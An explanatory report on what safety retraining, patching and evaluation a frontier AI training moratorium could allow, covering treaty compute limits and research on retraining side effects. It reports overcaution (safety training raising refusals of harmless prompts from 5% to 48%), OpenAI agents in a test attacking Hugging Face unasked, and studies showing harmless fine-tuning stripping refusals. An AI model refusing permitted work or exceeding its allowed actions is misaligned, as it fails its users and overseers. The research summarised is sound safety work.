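# Permitted Model Maintenance, Safety Retraining and Evaluation Under a Frontier AI Moratorium

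## What a training pause would stop and what it would leave running

A moratorium on frontier AI training is a binding halt, for a set time or until certain conditions are met, on training AI models more capable than existing ones. A frontier model is a general-purpose model, like those behind ChatGPT and Claude, at or near the highest capability available at the time. Supporters of a halt want time for research into controlling such systems and for governments to write rules. Existing models would mostly stay in use, and their developers would still need to correct faults, retrain them to refuse harmful requests, and test them for dangers nobody had thought of at release. Much of this work uses the same chips, methods and staff as building a more capable model, so the people drafting a moratorium have to specify which work may continue.

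No binding moratorium is in force as of early December 2026. In the United States, Senator Sanders of Vermont and Representative Casar of Texas unveiled a bill in September. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes banning superintelligence outright and pausing "advanced AI development" until a new federal regulator has written rules and set up model reviews. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that the bill faces long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take control of both houses in January, as Parekh's newsletter piece *AI: Pacing 2.0* (2026) points out, but they would still have to get a bill past President Trump, who told the UN General Assembly in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence," according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

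The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has drafted an international treaty. MIRI's *Summary* describes an agreement between the United States and China that would prohibit training above set limits and that other states could join later. The draft remains an example for governments to consider.

### From pretraining to patching

A frontier model is a large neural network whose behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers have the network predict each next fragment of a very large body of text and other data, and they adjust the weights after every batch to make later predictions more accurate. This takes weeks or months on many thousands of chips. Pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, and the one in which a model develops its foundational capabilities, according to UA.News' *A six-week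 pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Models pretrained with more computation tend to be more capable. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, gives this correlation as the reason most proposals set their limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. People who talk about pausing AI usually have pretraining in mind.

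A freshly pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, decline requests or finish a job. Developers add those habits in post-training, which covers all later training of the same model. In fine-tuning, they train it on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL suits programming because a computer can check code by running tests. Developers do most of their safety work in post-training, and models have also gained much of their skill at long, many-step tasks there. Training for safety and training for these skills use the same methods and differ in the examples chosen and the behavior that scores well.

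Evaluation comes next, though in practice developers test throughout. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do, and other tests measure what it tends to do when left alone. Red-teamers try to make the model or its safeguards fail. None of this changes the deployed weights, but evaluators sometimes train a copy of the model further to find out whether an ability that seems absent is hidden. That copy may be more capable than the original.

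In deployment, the developer puts the model on servers and adds standing instructions, tools such as web search, a memory of earlier work, and filters that screen requests and answers. The weights stay fixed after that, but the system can still become more capable, because a model gets further on the same task with better tools or more time to reason. Scholefield and colleagues found researchers divided on whether a limit on training compute should also count this later computation. Deployment can begin well before a public release. American companies often keep their strongest models internal for months, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy.

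Once a model is in service, its developer monitors it through logs, automatic classifiers and user complaints, and patches the problems it finds. A patch may change the weights or only the surrounding software. Recently, for example, outsiders had been harvesting the written-out reasoning of leading American models to train their own. Anthropic and OpenAI responded by hiding the full reasoning, running classifiers to flag extraction attempts, and checking any reasoning that customers' programs passed back. According to ChinaTalk, OpenAI says its red-teamers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning then fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic still expects attackers to find ways around the new safeguards, so a pause of several years would have to leave room for repeated fixes of this kind.

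Pretraining and reinforcement learning usually raise a model's capability. Fine-tuning may too, depending on the examples, and better tools can make a deployed system more capable without further training. Monitoring and testing do not themselves change a model's capability, though developers may use the results in later work that does.

### Eight kinds of work to classify

The stages above do not divide neatly into "development" and "maintenance", so a drafter has to decide on each activity separately.

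| Activity | What people do | Does it change the weights? | Can it raise capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software fixes and filters | Correct the code around a model; screen requests and answers | No | Rarely, though better tools can |
| Safety fine-tuning | Train the model on examples of wanted behaviour, such as refusing to help with a weapon | Yes | Usually little |
| Reinforcement learning | Score the model's attempts at tasks and train towards the good ones | Yes | Yes, often a great deal; it depends on the tasks |
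| Red-teaming | Try to make the model or its safeguards fail | No | Only if developers train on the findings |
| Capability evaluation | Measure what the model can do | Only in a copy, if evaluators train one | The copy may be more able |
| Interpretability | Study which internal parts of the network produce which behaviour | Not usually | Indirectly, through what researchers learn |
| Distillation | Train a second, usually smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one | It produces a new set of weights | Yes, for the second model |
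| Use of a model to do AI research | Have an existing model write code, design and run experiments | No | Yes, for the next model |

Distillation looks like routine maintenance when a company shrinks its own flagship model so that customers can run it more cheaply, but it can also help a company catch up with its competitors. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, has estimated that American companies' larger stock of chips should by itself give them a lead of about 13 months over Chinese companies, and that Chinese companies win back about six and a half of those months by distilling American models without permission. ChinaTalk, which reports the estimate, concedes that the evidence for it is scarce. Even if the true figure were half as large, distillation would still be a cheap way to gain capability. A rule against models "more capable than those that exist" would not prevent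 this, because a distilled model seldom exceeds its teacher, but a rule that held each developer to its own present level would.

Using a model to do AI research is harder still, because the model does not change and runs as it does for any customer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a company handing a growing share of AI development to its own systems, a trend that could, with enough compute, lead to an AI system able to design and build its successor unaided. Anthropic says it has not reached this point, known as recursive self-improvement. But a pause that stopped training and not this research would let a developer accumulate better training methods to use when the pause ended, or use them immediately in whatever training was still allowed. MIRI's draft tries to close the gap with separate restrictions on research, which cover methods that would greatly reduce the computation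 needed to train a general-purpose model.

### If a pause forbade everything, or permitted everything

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents, running in a test, attacked the AI company Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. If a moratorium forbade all eight activities, a developer that found this tendency in a model already in service could not train it out, screen for it with a new filter, or test how far it went. The only remedy left would be to withdraw the model. That is a coherent position, and some supporters of a halt might accept it, but withdrawal would disrupt everybody who had come to rely on the model and would not affect copies outside the developer's control.

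A pause enforced through chip design could also limit safety retraining. In October, more than two dozen researchers suggested that manufacturers stop making chips that can train new models and switch to "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but are of no practical use for training new ones. Two of them, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, explained the idea in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, where Holliday spoke of a pause of perhaps ten years, a long time to run a model without retraining it. Safety retraining needs the same operations as any other training, so how much of it could continue would depend on how tightly the designers restricted the new chips and on what happened to the old ones.

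A total ban would also waste the time that a pause is meant to provide. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposes a halt but argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two spent on alignment (the work of making models act as their developers intend) could greatly reduce the risk. He recalls seeing little sense in the 2023 calls for a pause because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones, but he thinks current models are a very rich source of insight into what goes wrong and how to prevent it. If he is right, most of the benefit of slowing down comes from experiments on existing models, and a rule that prohibited them would keep the drawbacks of a pause while losing much of that benefit.

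If the pause permitted all eight, a developer could cancel its next pretraining run, move the idle chips to reinforcement learning on its newest model, use that model to improve the training methods, and have a much more capable model a year later without breaking any rule. MIRI makes the general point that large training runs are not the only source of rapid gains. Anthropic provided a small example in November, when it postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Smaller-scale research continued inside the company, and Amodei expects it to make up part of the delay, UA.News reported.

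Between these extremes, proposals use one of three tests, or a mix of them, to separate permitted work from forbidden work. A compute test permits retraining up to a fixed number of FLOP and forbids anything larger. A capability test permits any change that doesn't make a model more capable than its reference model, the stored copy from the day the moratorium began, as measured by agreed evaluations. A purpose test permits work meant to repair or protect a model and forbids work meant to make it more capable.

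MIRI's draft sets a FLOP limit on training and a lower one on post-training, and lets an international technical body authorise particular runs for narrow safety or medical purposes. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence by capability, and include any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" human-level performance across a broad range of tasks. A regulator would therefore have to judge what a model might be able to do after further training, as well as what it can do now. PauseAI, a campaign group, included expected capabilities in its threshold but acknowledged, as Scholefield and colleagues note, that they are difficult to predict and that this part may be difficult to enforce.

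### Halting and pacing

Much of the public argument in autumn 2026 was about something milder than a moratorium. In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", by which he meant that companies should take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and that outside evaluators should confirm they had done so. He wrote that this "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He proposed three steps: giving evaluators employee-like access inside each company, having companies in democratic countries agree on shared limits, and then trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. His second essay outlined legislation that included a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic is running a first trial of such a limit, with a short waiting period before it uses a new model to work on successors.

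OpenAI's leaders took a similar position on the same day. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, and propose limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). By then, OpenAI had also voluntarily paused some of its own training and evaluation for a time.

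People use the word "pacing" loosely. ChinaTalk reserves it for measures that slow the growth of capability, such as limits on compute or on the use of AI to automate AI research. It excludes rules that make companies hold back a finished model for longer testing, since training continues at full speed during such a delay. For maintenance, the difference between pacing and a halt matters more. A paced developer may do every kind of work on the list, only more slowly or with more checks, so misclassifying a retraining run causes only a short delay. Under a halt, whether a run is allowed depends entirely on whether it counts as repair or improvement.

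Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that its benefits are great. He also believes that it can be developed safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The worry about authoritarian states is mostly an argument against a pause by one side. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would favour a pause that bound all the relevant parties, and finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he is confident that AI can be built safely. ChinaTalk argues that the worry is weaker even for one-sided measures, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models that a slower American frontier would slow them too. However, its analysis concerns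 pacing and release delays, and a full stop of several years would give Chinese companies far longer to catch up.

MIRI's researchers, by contrast, think that if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely outcome is catastrophe, and on that view the forgone benefits weigh very little. To address the fear that a rival will build it first, they propose an agreement that binds the United States and China, with inspectors monitoring the chips. The proposal is serious on paper, but Nautilus observes that both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation. Trump's stated reason is that he will not stifle the growth of something he expects to be bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

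Critics have also attacked pacing as too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a safety non-profit, who thinks nothing in Amodei's plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically. In the same article, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue that regulating models case by case is bound to fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine what dangers a model may later pose. They were criticising Amodei, but their argument also applies to the exemptions in a moratorium, since an inspector who approves a safety retraining run has to make the same sort of judgement about the resulting model.

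## How patching and safety retraining change a model

Some safety fixes leave a model's weights alone and change only the behaviour their developers want to change. An inspector could approve these with little review. Training that changes the weights can also change other behaviour. One round of safety retraining halved a model's accuracy on maths and science questions, and training on a hundred harmless examples removed most of a model's refusals. Other retraining runs had side effects too small to measure. The training data seems to matter at least as much as the method, which is a problem for a treaty because datasets are much harder to specify than methods.

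### The methods, from lightest to heaviest

The lightest fix is to add a rule, such as an order to refuse help with malware, to the instructions that a developer places ahead of every conversation. The model reads the rule together with the user's request and usually answers differently, though only a text file has changed. A developer can also use a separate filter, often a smaller model, to block requests or draft answers that it classifies as dangerous. Some of the caution that customers see in a commercial model comes from this filter. When Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, sent 1,200 hazardous test prompts to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the provider blocked 96 and another 115 came back empty, leaving no answer to judge for more than one prompt in six.

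Filters can also survive retraining. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated twenty ways to govern models in use and concluded that fine-tuning removes the safeguards inside a model, while controls the platform applies from outside can persist. These controls work only on the platform, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model with no filter and any instructions they like.

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method that changes the weights. For a safety fix, developers train the model on prompts with corrected answers, such as a request for a phishing email paired with a refusal. Each batch of examples changes the weights slightly to make the corrected answers more likely. Developers can adjust every weight, which produces a new set of the same size, or use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on.

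The corrected answers used in retraining can come from the faulty model itself. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 develop training methods to correct ten faults in small open models. For sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's mistaken belief, 98% of the agents' methods used better answers that the faulty model had produced.

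Preference training uses a better and a worse answer to each prompt and adjusts the weights to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse. In the work by Chen and colleagues, 95% of the methods against power-seeking used it. Against jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safeguards, the agents began with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference training once preference training scored better.

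Reinforcement learning for safety works as it does for programming tasks, except that the scorer grades how safe each answer is. Developers supply prompts but no corrected answers. The scorer is often another language model with a marking guide. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o graded whether the model's written reasoning checked the request for harmful intent, whether the reasoning and answer were both free of harmful content, whether the two agreed, and whether the answer offered something useful.

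A model can reach a high score in ways its developers did not intend, such as by refusing too much. Before safety training, a model with 7 billion weights refused about 5% of harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. Afterward, it refused 48%. When Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts to the training mix and rewarded helpful answers to them, the rate fell to 22%, still several times its original level.

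All these methods teach a model to decline requests, but a model that declines to explain a nerve agent may still contain the relevant chemical knowledge. Knowledge removal, or unlearning, aims to remove that knowledge. Developers use texts on the unwanted subject and texts on everything the model should keep to train it to do badly on the first and as well as before on the second. If this works, the model answers questions on the unwanted subject as though it had never been trained on it. Unlearning is the only method here intended to lower capability. Lowering it in one area alone is difficult because the chemistry of weapons overlaps with that of medicines and pesticides.

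### Why a narrow change spreads

The weights that help a neural network produce refusals are also used for arithmetic, translation and small talk, so adjusting them to make one answer more likely changes how the network computes its other answers.

Sun and colleagues put this into a formula. In one training step, the reasoning ability that a model loses to safety training is approximately

−η ⟨g_s, g_r⟩

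where η is the size of the step, g_s is the direction in which the safety examples push the weights, and g_r is the direction in which maths and coding examples would push them. The angle brackets stand for a product that is positive when the two directions broadly agree and negative when they conflict. If they agree, the loss comes out negative, meaning that safety training improves reasoning slightly as a by-product. If they conflict, reasoning suffers. Sun and colleagues therefore subtract from each safety update whatever part of it points against the reasoning update. This protects only the abilities that the reasoning examples cover, and the formula is an approximation for small steps, so some loss can still build up over hundreds of them.

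In the best-known case of spreading, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models in 2025 on code with hidden security holes and found that the models then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Most of the effect disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course, so the models had apparently learned something about the intent behind the code.

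*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traces the spread of misbehaviour to a pattern of internal activity, a sort of character, that the model already had before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on bad data from four unrelated fields drew on the same pattern. Blocking it throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. Other work is consistent with this. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for the attention heads (components that pass information between words) most closely tied to the misbehaviour, and finds three of the top five in the same places in every fine-tuned version. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning shifted a model's internal activity in similar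 ways on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts, though the resulting misbehaviour varied from one question to the next.

The effect may be less dependable than these results suggest. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found that narrow fine-tuning caused misalignment, but the extent depended heavily on seemingly minor properties of the training data, and some of the measured misalignment may reflect the choice of test questions. If broad side effects appear or vanish with small details of the data, someone approving a retraining run can't predict them from a short description of the dataset.

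Damage from bad fine-tuning is harder to undo than to prevent. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that editing the weights afterwards left the bad disposition in place. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a model that could read images was badly fine-tuned and then gave an entirely invented description of a picture, which a judge scored 95 for misalignment. Further training on harmless data lowered the score for the same picture to 55, but this is only one example, and the cure was partial.

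### Harmless updates that remove safeguards

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when a careful developer has avoided bad data. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They took two open models, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and strengthened their refusals with either 256 or about 10,000 extra safety examples. Neither model then complied with any of the harmful requests in the test. Next, they fine-tuned the models on 100 everyday instructions with harmless answers from the public Alpaca dataset. The Llama model with 256 safety examples now complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests, and the one with about 10,000 complied with 59.6%. The Qwen figures were 72.4% and 67.5%.

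To test whether only a few of the hundred examples were weakening the refusals, Guo and colleagues picked the examples that conflicted least with safety. Compliance still exceeded 52% in every version of the Llama model, compared with 63% to 83% for random examples, though one selection method did no better than random selection on the version with the most safety training. Choosing examples this way helps, but almost any change of this size is enough to disturb the refusals.

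The fine-tuned model could still detect harmful requests. Signals associated with refusing rose inside it, but signals for complying rose higher. Guo and colleagues copied the safe model's last-layer activity into the fine-tuned model at the point where the answer begins, which restored 96.9% of the safe model's lean towards refusing. They conclude that refusal depends on a small mechanism near the output, which controls whether the model acts on harm it has already detected.

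Two small repairs fit this account. When Guo and colleagues made the fine-tuned Llama model begin each answer with words like "I'm sorry", its compliance dropped from 85.7% to about 35% with no change to the weights. Retraining it on ten safety examples brought compliance to zero. After a much longer fine-tuning run on 5,000 harmless examples, fifty safety examples were enough. The Llama models retrained this way scored 0.4 to 2.1 points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, but one reading-comprehension score fell by more than 10 points.

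The harmless fine-tuning also reduced general ability, by more than Guo and colleagues suggest when they call the loss mild compared with the loss of safety. The released Llama model's MMLU score fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the hundred examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Qwen's score fell less, from 74.3% to 69.7% and 50.6% after the same numbers of examples. LoRA did far less damage. After a hundred examples, Llama still scored 68.2% on MMLU and complied with only 2.4% of harmful requests, though compliance rose to 44.8% after 5,000. These are small models, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether frontier models are as fragile. If they are, a moratorium that allowed routine updates but not safety repairs would leave models less safe with each update.

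### Reasoning gained, refusals lost, and the reverse

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before answering, and training for this skill seems to weaken refusals. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared a general Qwen model with 32 billion weights to s1.1-32B, a version that other researchers had fine-tuned on worked solutions. The fine-tuning raised average accuracy on three maths and science tests from 40.8% to 63.4%, but it also raised the share of harmful questions that the model answered harmfully from 16.7% to 60.4%.

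Huang and colleagues then retrained s1.1-32B for safety with 1,000 examples, which took about ten minutes on eight chips. In one version, every example had the same short reasoning followed by a flat refusal. The share of harmful answers to harmful questions fell to 0.8%. But average accuracy fell to 32.5%, lower than before the model was trained to reason, perhaps because it had learned to reason briefly about everything. In the other version, the examples reasoned at length. Accuracy fell only to 56.3%, but 30.8% of answers to harmful questions were still harmful. Training a different reasoning model, LIMO, on the longer examples lowered its score on a science test by eight points and made it no safer.

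Safety training can make a model worse at other tasks. Researchers call this loss the safety tax, and evidence from 2026 suggests that it is avoidable, at least on the abilities they choose to measure. They have found ways to reduce it, including a method reviewed in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) that, during safety training, freezes the weights that matter most for reasoning. But many researchers regard the tax as a general law. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines it as a sacrifice that safety fine-tuning "will inevitably" make, and cites earlier work in which training on human feedback made models somewhat worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering questions.

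### The November 2026 study of loss and recovery

Latif and colleagues, at Cognizant's AI lab, studied which stages of training make a model less safe, and whether developers can restore safety without losing reasoning ability. They began with OLMo 3, an open family of models with 7 billion weights. Its developers published the weights from every stage of training, which is rare, and made two branches from the same pretrained model: Instruct, for ordinary conversation, and Think, for long reasoning. Latif's team tested the model from each stage on two public collections of harmful requests, SORRY-Bench and AILuminate, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge the final answers. The table gives the percentage of answers it judged unsafe.

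| Stage | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Preference training | 5.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning produced nearly all of the safety gains in OLMo 3's Think and Instruct branches. Preference training, which many people consider a safety method, made both branches less safe. Reinforcement learning then fully reversed that loss only for Think on SORRY-Bench. It partly reversed the loss for Think on AILuminate and Instruct on SORRY-Bench, and made Instruct slightly less safe on AILuminate. Think was less safe than Instruct at every stage, but the branches also differ in their data and goals, so the gap can't be attributed to reasoning alone. Other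 OLMo 3 variants went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, and their safety depended on what the training rewarded. On SORRY-Bench, the variant trained to follow instructions gave unsafe answers 10.3% of the time. The variant trained on general tasks did so 55.7% of the time, more often than the pretrained model it started from.

Latif and colleagues found that turning on a model's reasoning can make it less safe without any training. To separate the effect of reasoning from that of training, they tested Qwen3, a family of models in which users can switch long reasoning on or off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the share of unsafe answers rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion weights, and by about nine points from 31.7% in the next size up. The two largest models started at 16.4% and 18.3% and rose only 2.5 and 1.7 points, and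 the 1.7-point increase narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. When the researchers also counted harmful material in the visible reasoning, the increase was 5 to 13 points at every size, well beyond chance.

For the recovery, they chose VibeThinker-3B, a small model from the Chinese company Weibo that does very well on maths tests. Its unsafe rate on 200 held-out harmful prompts, counting reasoning and answer together, was 15.4%, compared with 10.5% for Qwen2.5-3B, the model Weibo built it from.

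In each round, their recovery method, ESPG, makes 30 copies of the model, adds random noise to the weights of each, and has Claude Opus 4.8 grade the copies' answers to a few training prompts. It then moves the model's weights towards the noise that scored well, which avoids the usual calculation of how to adjust each weight. The training set had only 30 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, and the grading rewarded refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest helpfully. During training the model also saw a safety instruction, which made good answers common enough to learn from. The testers removed that instruction because people who download an open model may not use one.

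An anchor keeps the model close to its starting point. After each round,

new weights = current weights + α × (direction that scored well) − αλ × (current weights − starting weights)

where α is the step size and λ the strength of the anchor. With the values in the study, every round pulled the weights back by 0.5% of the distance they had travelled.

ESPG reduced unsafe responses from 15.4% to 9.9%, a little below the rate of the model that had never had reasoning training. The same method without the anchor reduced them to 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. GRPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning, reduced them only to 15.2%. Latif and colleagues measured capability with 200 competition maths problems. VibeThinker solved 93.0% before recovery, 92.5% after ESPG (one fewer problem), 91.5% after ESPG without the anchor, and 88.0% after GRPO (ten fewer).

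The result is encouraging, but the evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers. Latif and colleagues trained each version once, tested general ability only on maths, and did not test whether the recovered model refuses harmless requests more often. Claude Opus 4.8 graded both the training and the final test, and the team had checked earlier experiments against the same 200 test prompts. GRPO also had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method. When the team repeated one kind of safety test on the same GRPO model, its score went from three points worse than the original model's to five and a half points better, a change as large as the effect of ESPG. For that reason, the main results average eight responses to each prompt. They support only the claim that, in one small model, developers undid a safety loss from reasoning training with little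 change in maths ability.

The distance between a retrained model's weights and those of the reference model is a poor guide to its behaviour, so using the anchor to limit that distance would not reliably limit changes in behaviour. Training on a hundred harmless examples can't have moved the Llama model's weights very far, but it removed most of the model's refusals.

### Safety training that keeps ability

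Sun and colleagues tested on a larger scale whether safety training must reduce ability. They trained three small models that DeepSeek had made from its reasoning model R1, and R1 itself, which has 671 billion weights. They rewarded correct answers to maths, coding and general problems as well as safety, and removed conflicting updates as described above. For the 14-billion-weight model, the average safety score rose from 65.8 to 94.3 and the average on five general tests from 73.4 to 73.8. On the general tests, the smallest model gained 1.5 points and the 7-billion-weight model lost 0.7. For the full R1, the share of responses whose reasoning passed a safety check rose from 38% to 73%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

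Competing methods did worse on the 14-billion model. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of safety reasoning lowered its general average to 68.7, and a reinforcement learning method lowered it to 64.4. The 7-billion model lost only 0.7 points overall but fell from 39.8% to 33.7% on one of the two coding tests. The 14-billion model's apparent gain includes one extra correct answer on a 30-question exam, and the model lost three points on MMLU. Overall, the results suggest that safety improved greatly and general ability stayed roughly the same.

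The safety run preserved the model's ability partly through more capability training. When Sun and colleagues left out the maths and coding problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on maths and 3.6 lower on coding, and it was no safer. An inspector who opened the training set would find thousands of problems of the kind developers use to make a model more capable, which the developers of this run consider a proper part of the set.

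Chen and colleagues studied safety retraining on a model near the frontier, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's safety training. They let Claude Sonnet 5 try more than fifty training sets on it over about 60 hours. The best set had roughly 2,400 examples, which is tiny by industry standards, and brought the early version's score in a simulated behavioural audit to 65%, against 72% for the released model. They rejected any set that worsened one of the ten faults while fixing the others, made the model better at noticing that it was in a test, or made it refuse more harmless requests. The need for these rules suggests that such side effects are common.

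With the small open models, Chen and colleagues also rejected any method that clearly lowered scores on general knowledge, school arithmetic or following instructions. Some proposals from experienced human researchers improved safety but failed this check. Chen and colleagues concede that methods that passed may still have harmed untested abilities.

### Which changes leave capability alone

Filters and new instructions are the easy case because they leave the reference model's weights unchanged. The exception is a change that gives the model more resources, such as longer reasoning or better tools.

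Training on small sets of refusals comes next. Ten to fifty examples repaired the models that Guo and colleagues had damaged, and ESPG needed thirty prompts. There was no sign of a large gain in ability in either case. But supervised fine-tuning can also add ability, and training on worked solutions instead of refusals raised s1.1-32B's score by 22.6 points. Preference training on a narrow fault probably belongs with the small patches, but the OLMo 3 results show that it can make a model less safe. Knowledge removal should only lower ability, though how much it lowers ability in neighbouring subjects is an open question.

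No presumption can apply to reinforcement learning, because a run may be as small as a safety patch or include thousands of coding problems, which developers have good safety reasons to include. The same is true of any run that mixes safety data with general tasks, whatever the training method.

Another difficulty is that almost all this research looks for losses in capability, while a moratorium requires checks for gains, so published results offer little help. Chen and colleagues disqualified methods that lowered general scores but had no reason to disqualify one that raised them. Sun and colleagues define the safety tax so that any gain counts as a tax of zero. A moratorium would also have to cover training that restores lost capabilities. A developer whose safety patch lowered a model's maths score by five points will want to recover them. This sounds like maintenance because it returns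 the model to the level of its reference copy, but it uses ordinary capability training, which does not automatically stop at that level.

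## Limits on retraining compute

Inspectors can count the operations in a training run even when they can't tell from the data whether the run repairs a model or improves it. The number of FLOP depends on the size of the model and the amount of data, so a developer knows it roughly before the run begins, and a treaty can forbid runs above a fixed figure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) treats this as second best to limiting training by what the finished model can do, which nobody can predict with confidence beforehand. It also argues that a numerical limit avoids disputes between governments that interpret the same words differently.

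### The limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI has published two versions of its draft, one in the paper by Scher and colleagues and the other on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Both set the same limits. Under Article IV of the website version, anyone could carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without telling an inspector. Governments would have to report runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP to a new international agency before the runs started, and would ban anything larger. They would also ban post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP, a tenth of the general limit.

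Maintenance falls under the 10^23 limit on post-training. If Anyone Builds It's *Article II* defines post-training as any training run after pretraining, plus any training of a model that existed before the treaty, so a developer could not resume pretraining an old model under the higher limit. It defines a training run as any computation that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning and RL, whether or not the method calculates how to adjust each weight. This would include ESPG, the noise-based recovery method that Latif and colleagues tried, but not new instructions, filters or tools.

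The draft counts the operations a run performs or their equivalent in 16-bit arithmetic, whichever is higher. Developers therefore can't lower the count by using less precise numbers, which chips process faster.

Scher and colleagues wanted a separate limit on post-training because of the models already in circulation. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and developers have released the weights of many of them. Governments can't realistically stop people from using these models, but they can stop people from changing them much, because large changes take a lot of chips. The lower figure of 10^22 is based on what a small group could do. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform that many operations. Hobbyists wouldn't reach that scale by accident, and models trained at it have so far seemed harmless.

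That last reason holds for a model trained from scratch, but not for a 10^22 FLOP run on a frontier model, because that model starts with everything it learned in earlier training.

For a run in the supervised band, the developer would submit its training code and a FLOP estimate, and let inspectors look at the data. The agency could ask for copies of the model during training and order a halt if it saw worrying behaviour. In the website version, a run is approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period and governments can appeal against long delays. The paper's version is stricter and requires an American and a Chinese inspector, both at the data centre, to approve the run in writing before it starts. The code may use only techniques from an approved list. A company with a new method for training out deception would first have to get the method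 onto the list, and then either inspector could hold up the run. Fixes below 10^22 FLOP are exempt from these requirements.

The draft also allows exemptions. In the website version, the Executive Council, which oversees the agency, can exempt specific activities by a two-thirds vote. In the paper, the agency's technical staff grant exemptions, and each member of the council, at first only the United States and China, can veto them. An exempt run could exceed 10^24 FLOP under supervision, and a smaller one could get a presumption of approval. Both versions list safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology as examples. Neither lists safety retraining, so it would have to qualify as one of the "other activities" that the head of the agency considers safe.

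*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a predecessor of the draft, also starts from 10^24 FLOP but would ban the deployment, possession and use of any system above it, as well as its development. A developer could not repair such a model because nobody could lawfully run it. From 10^21 FLOP up to the cap, developers would have to show that they were following suitable safeguards.

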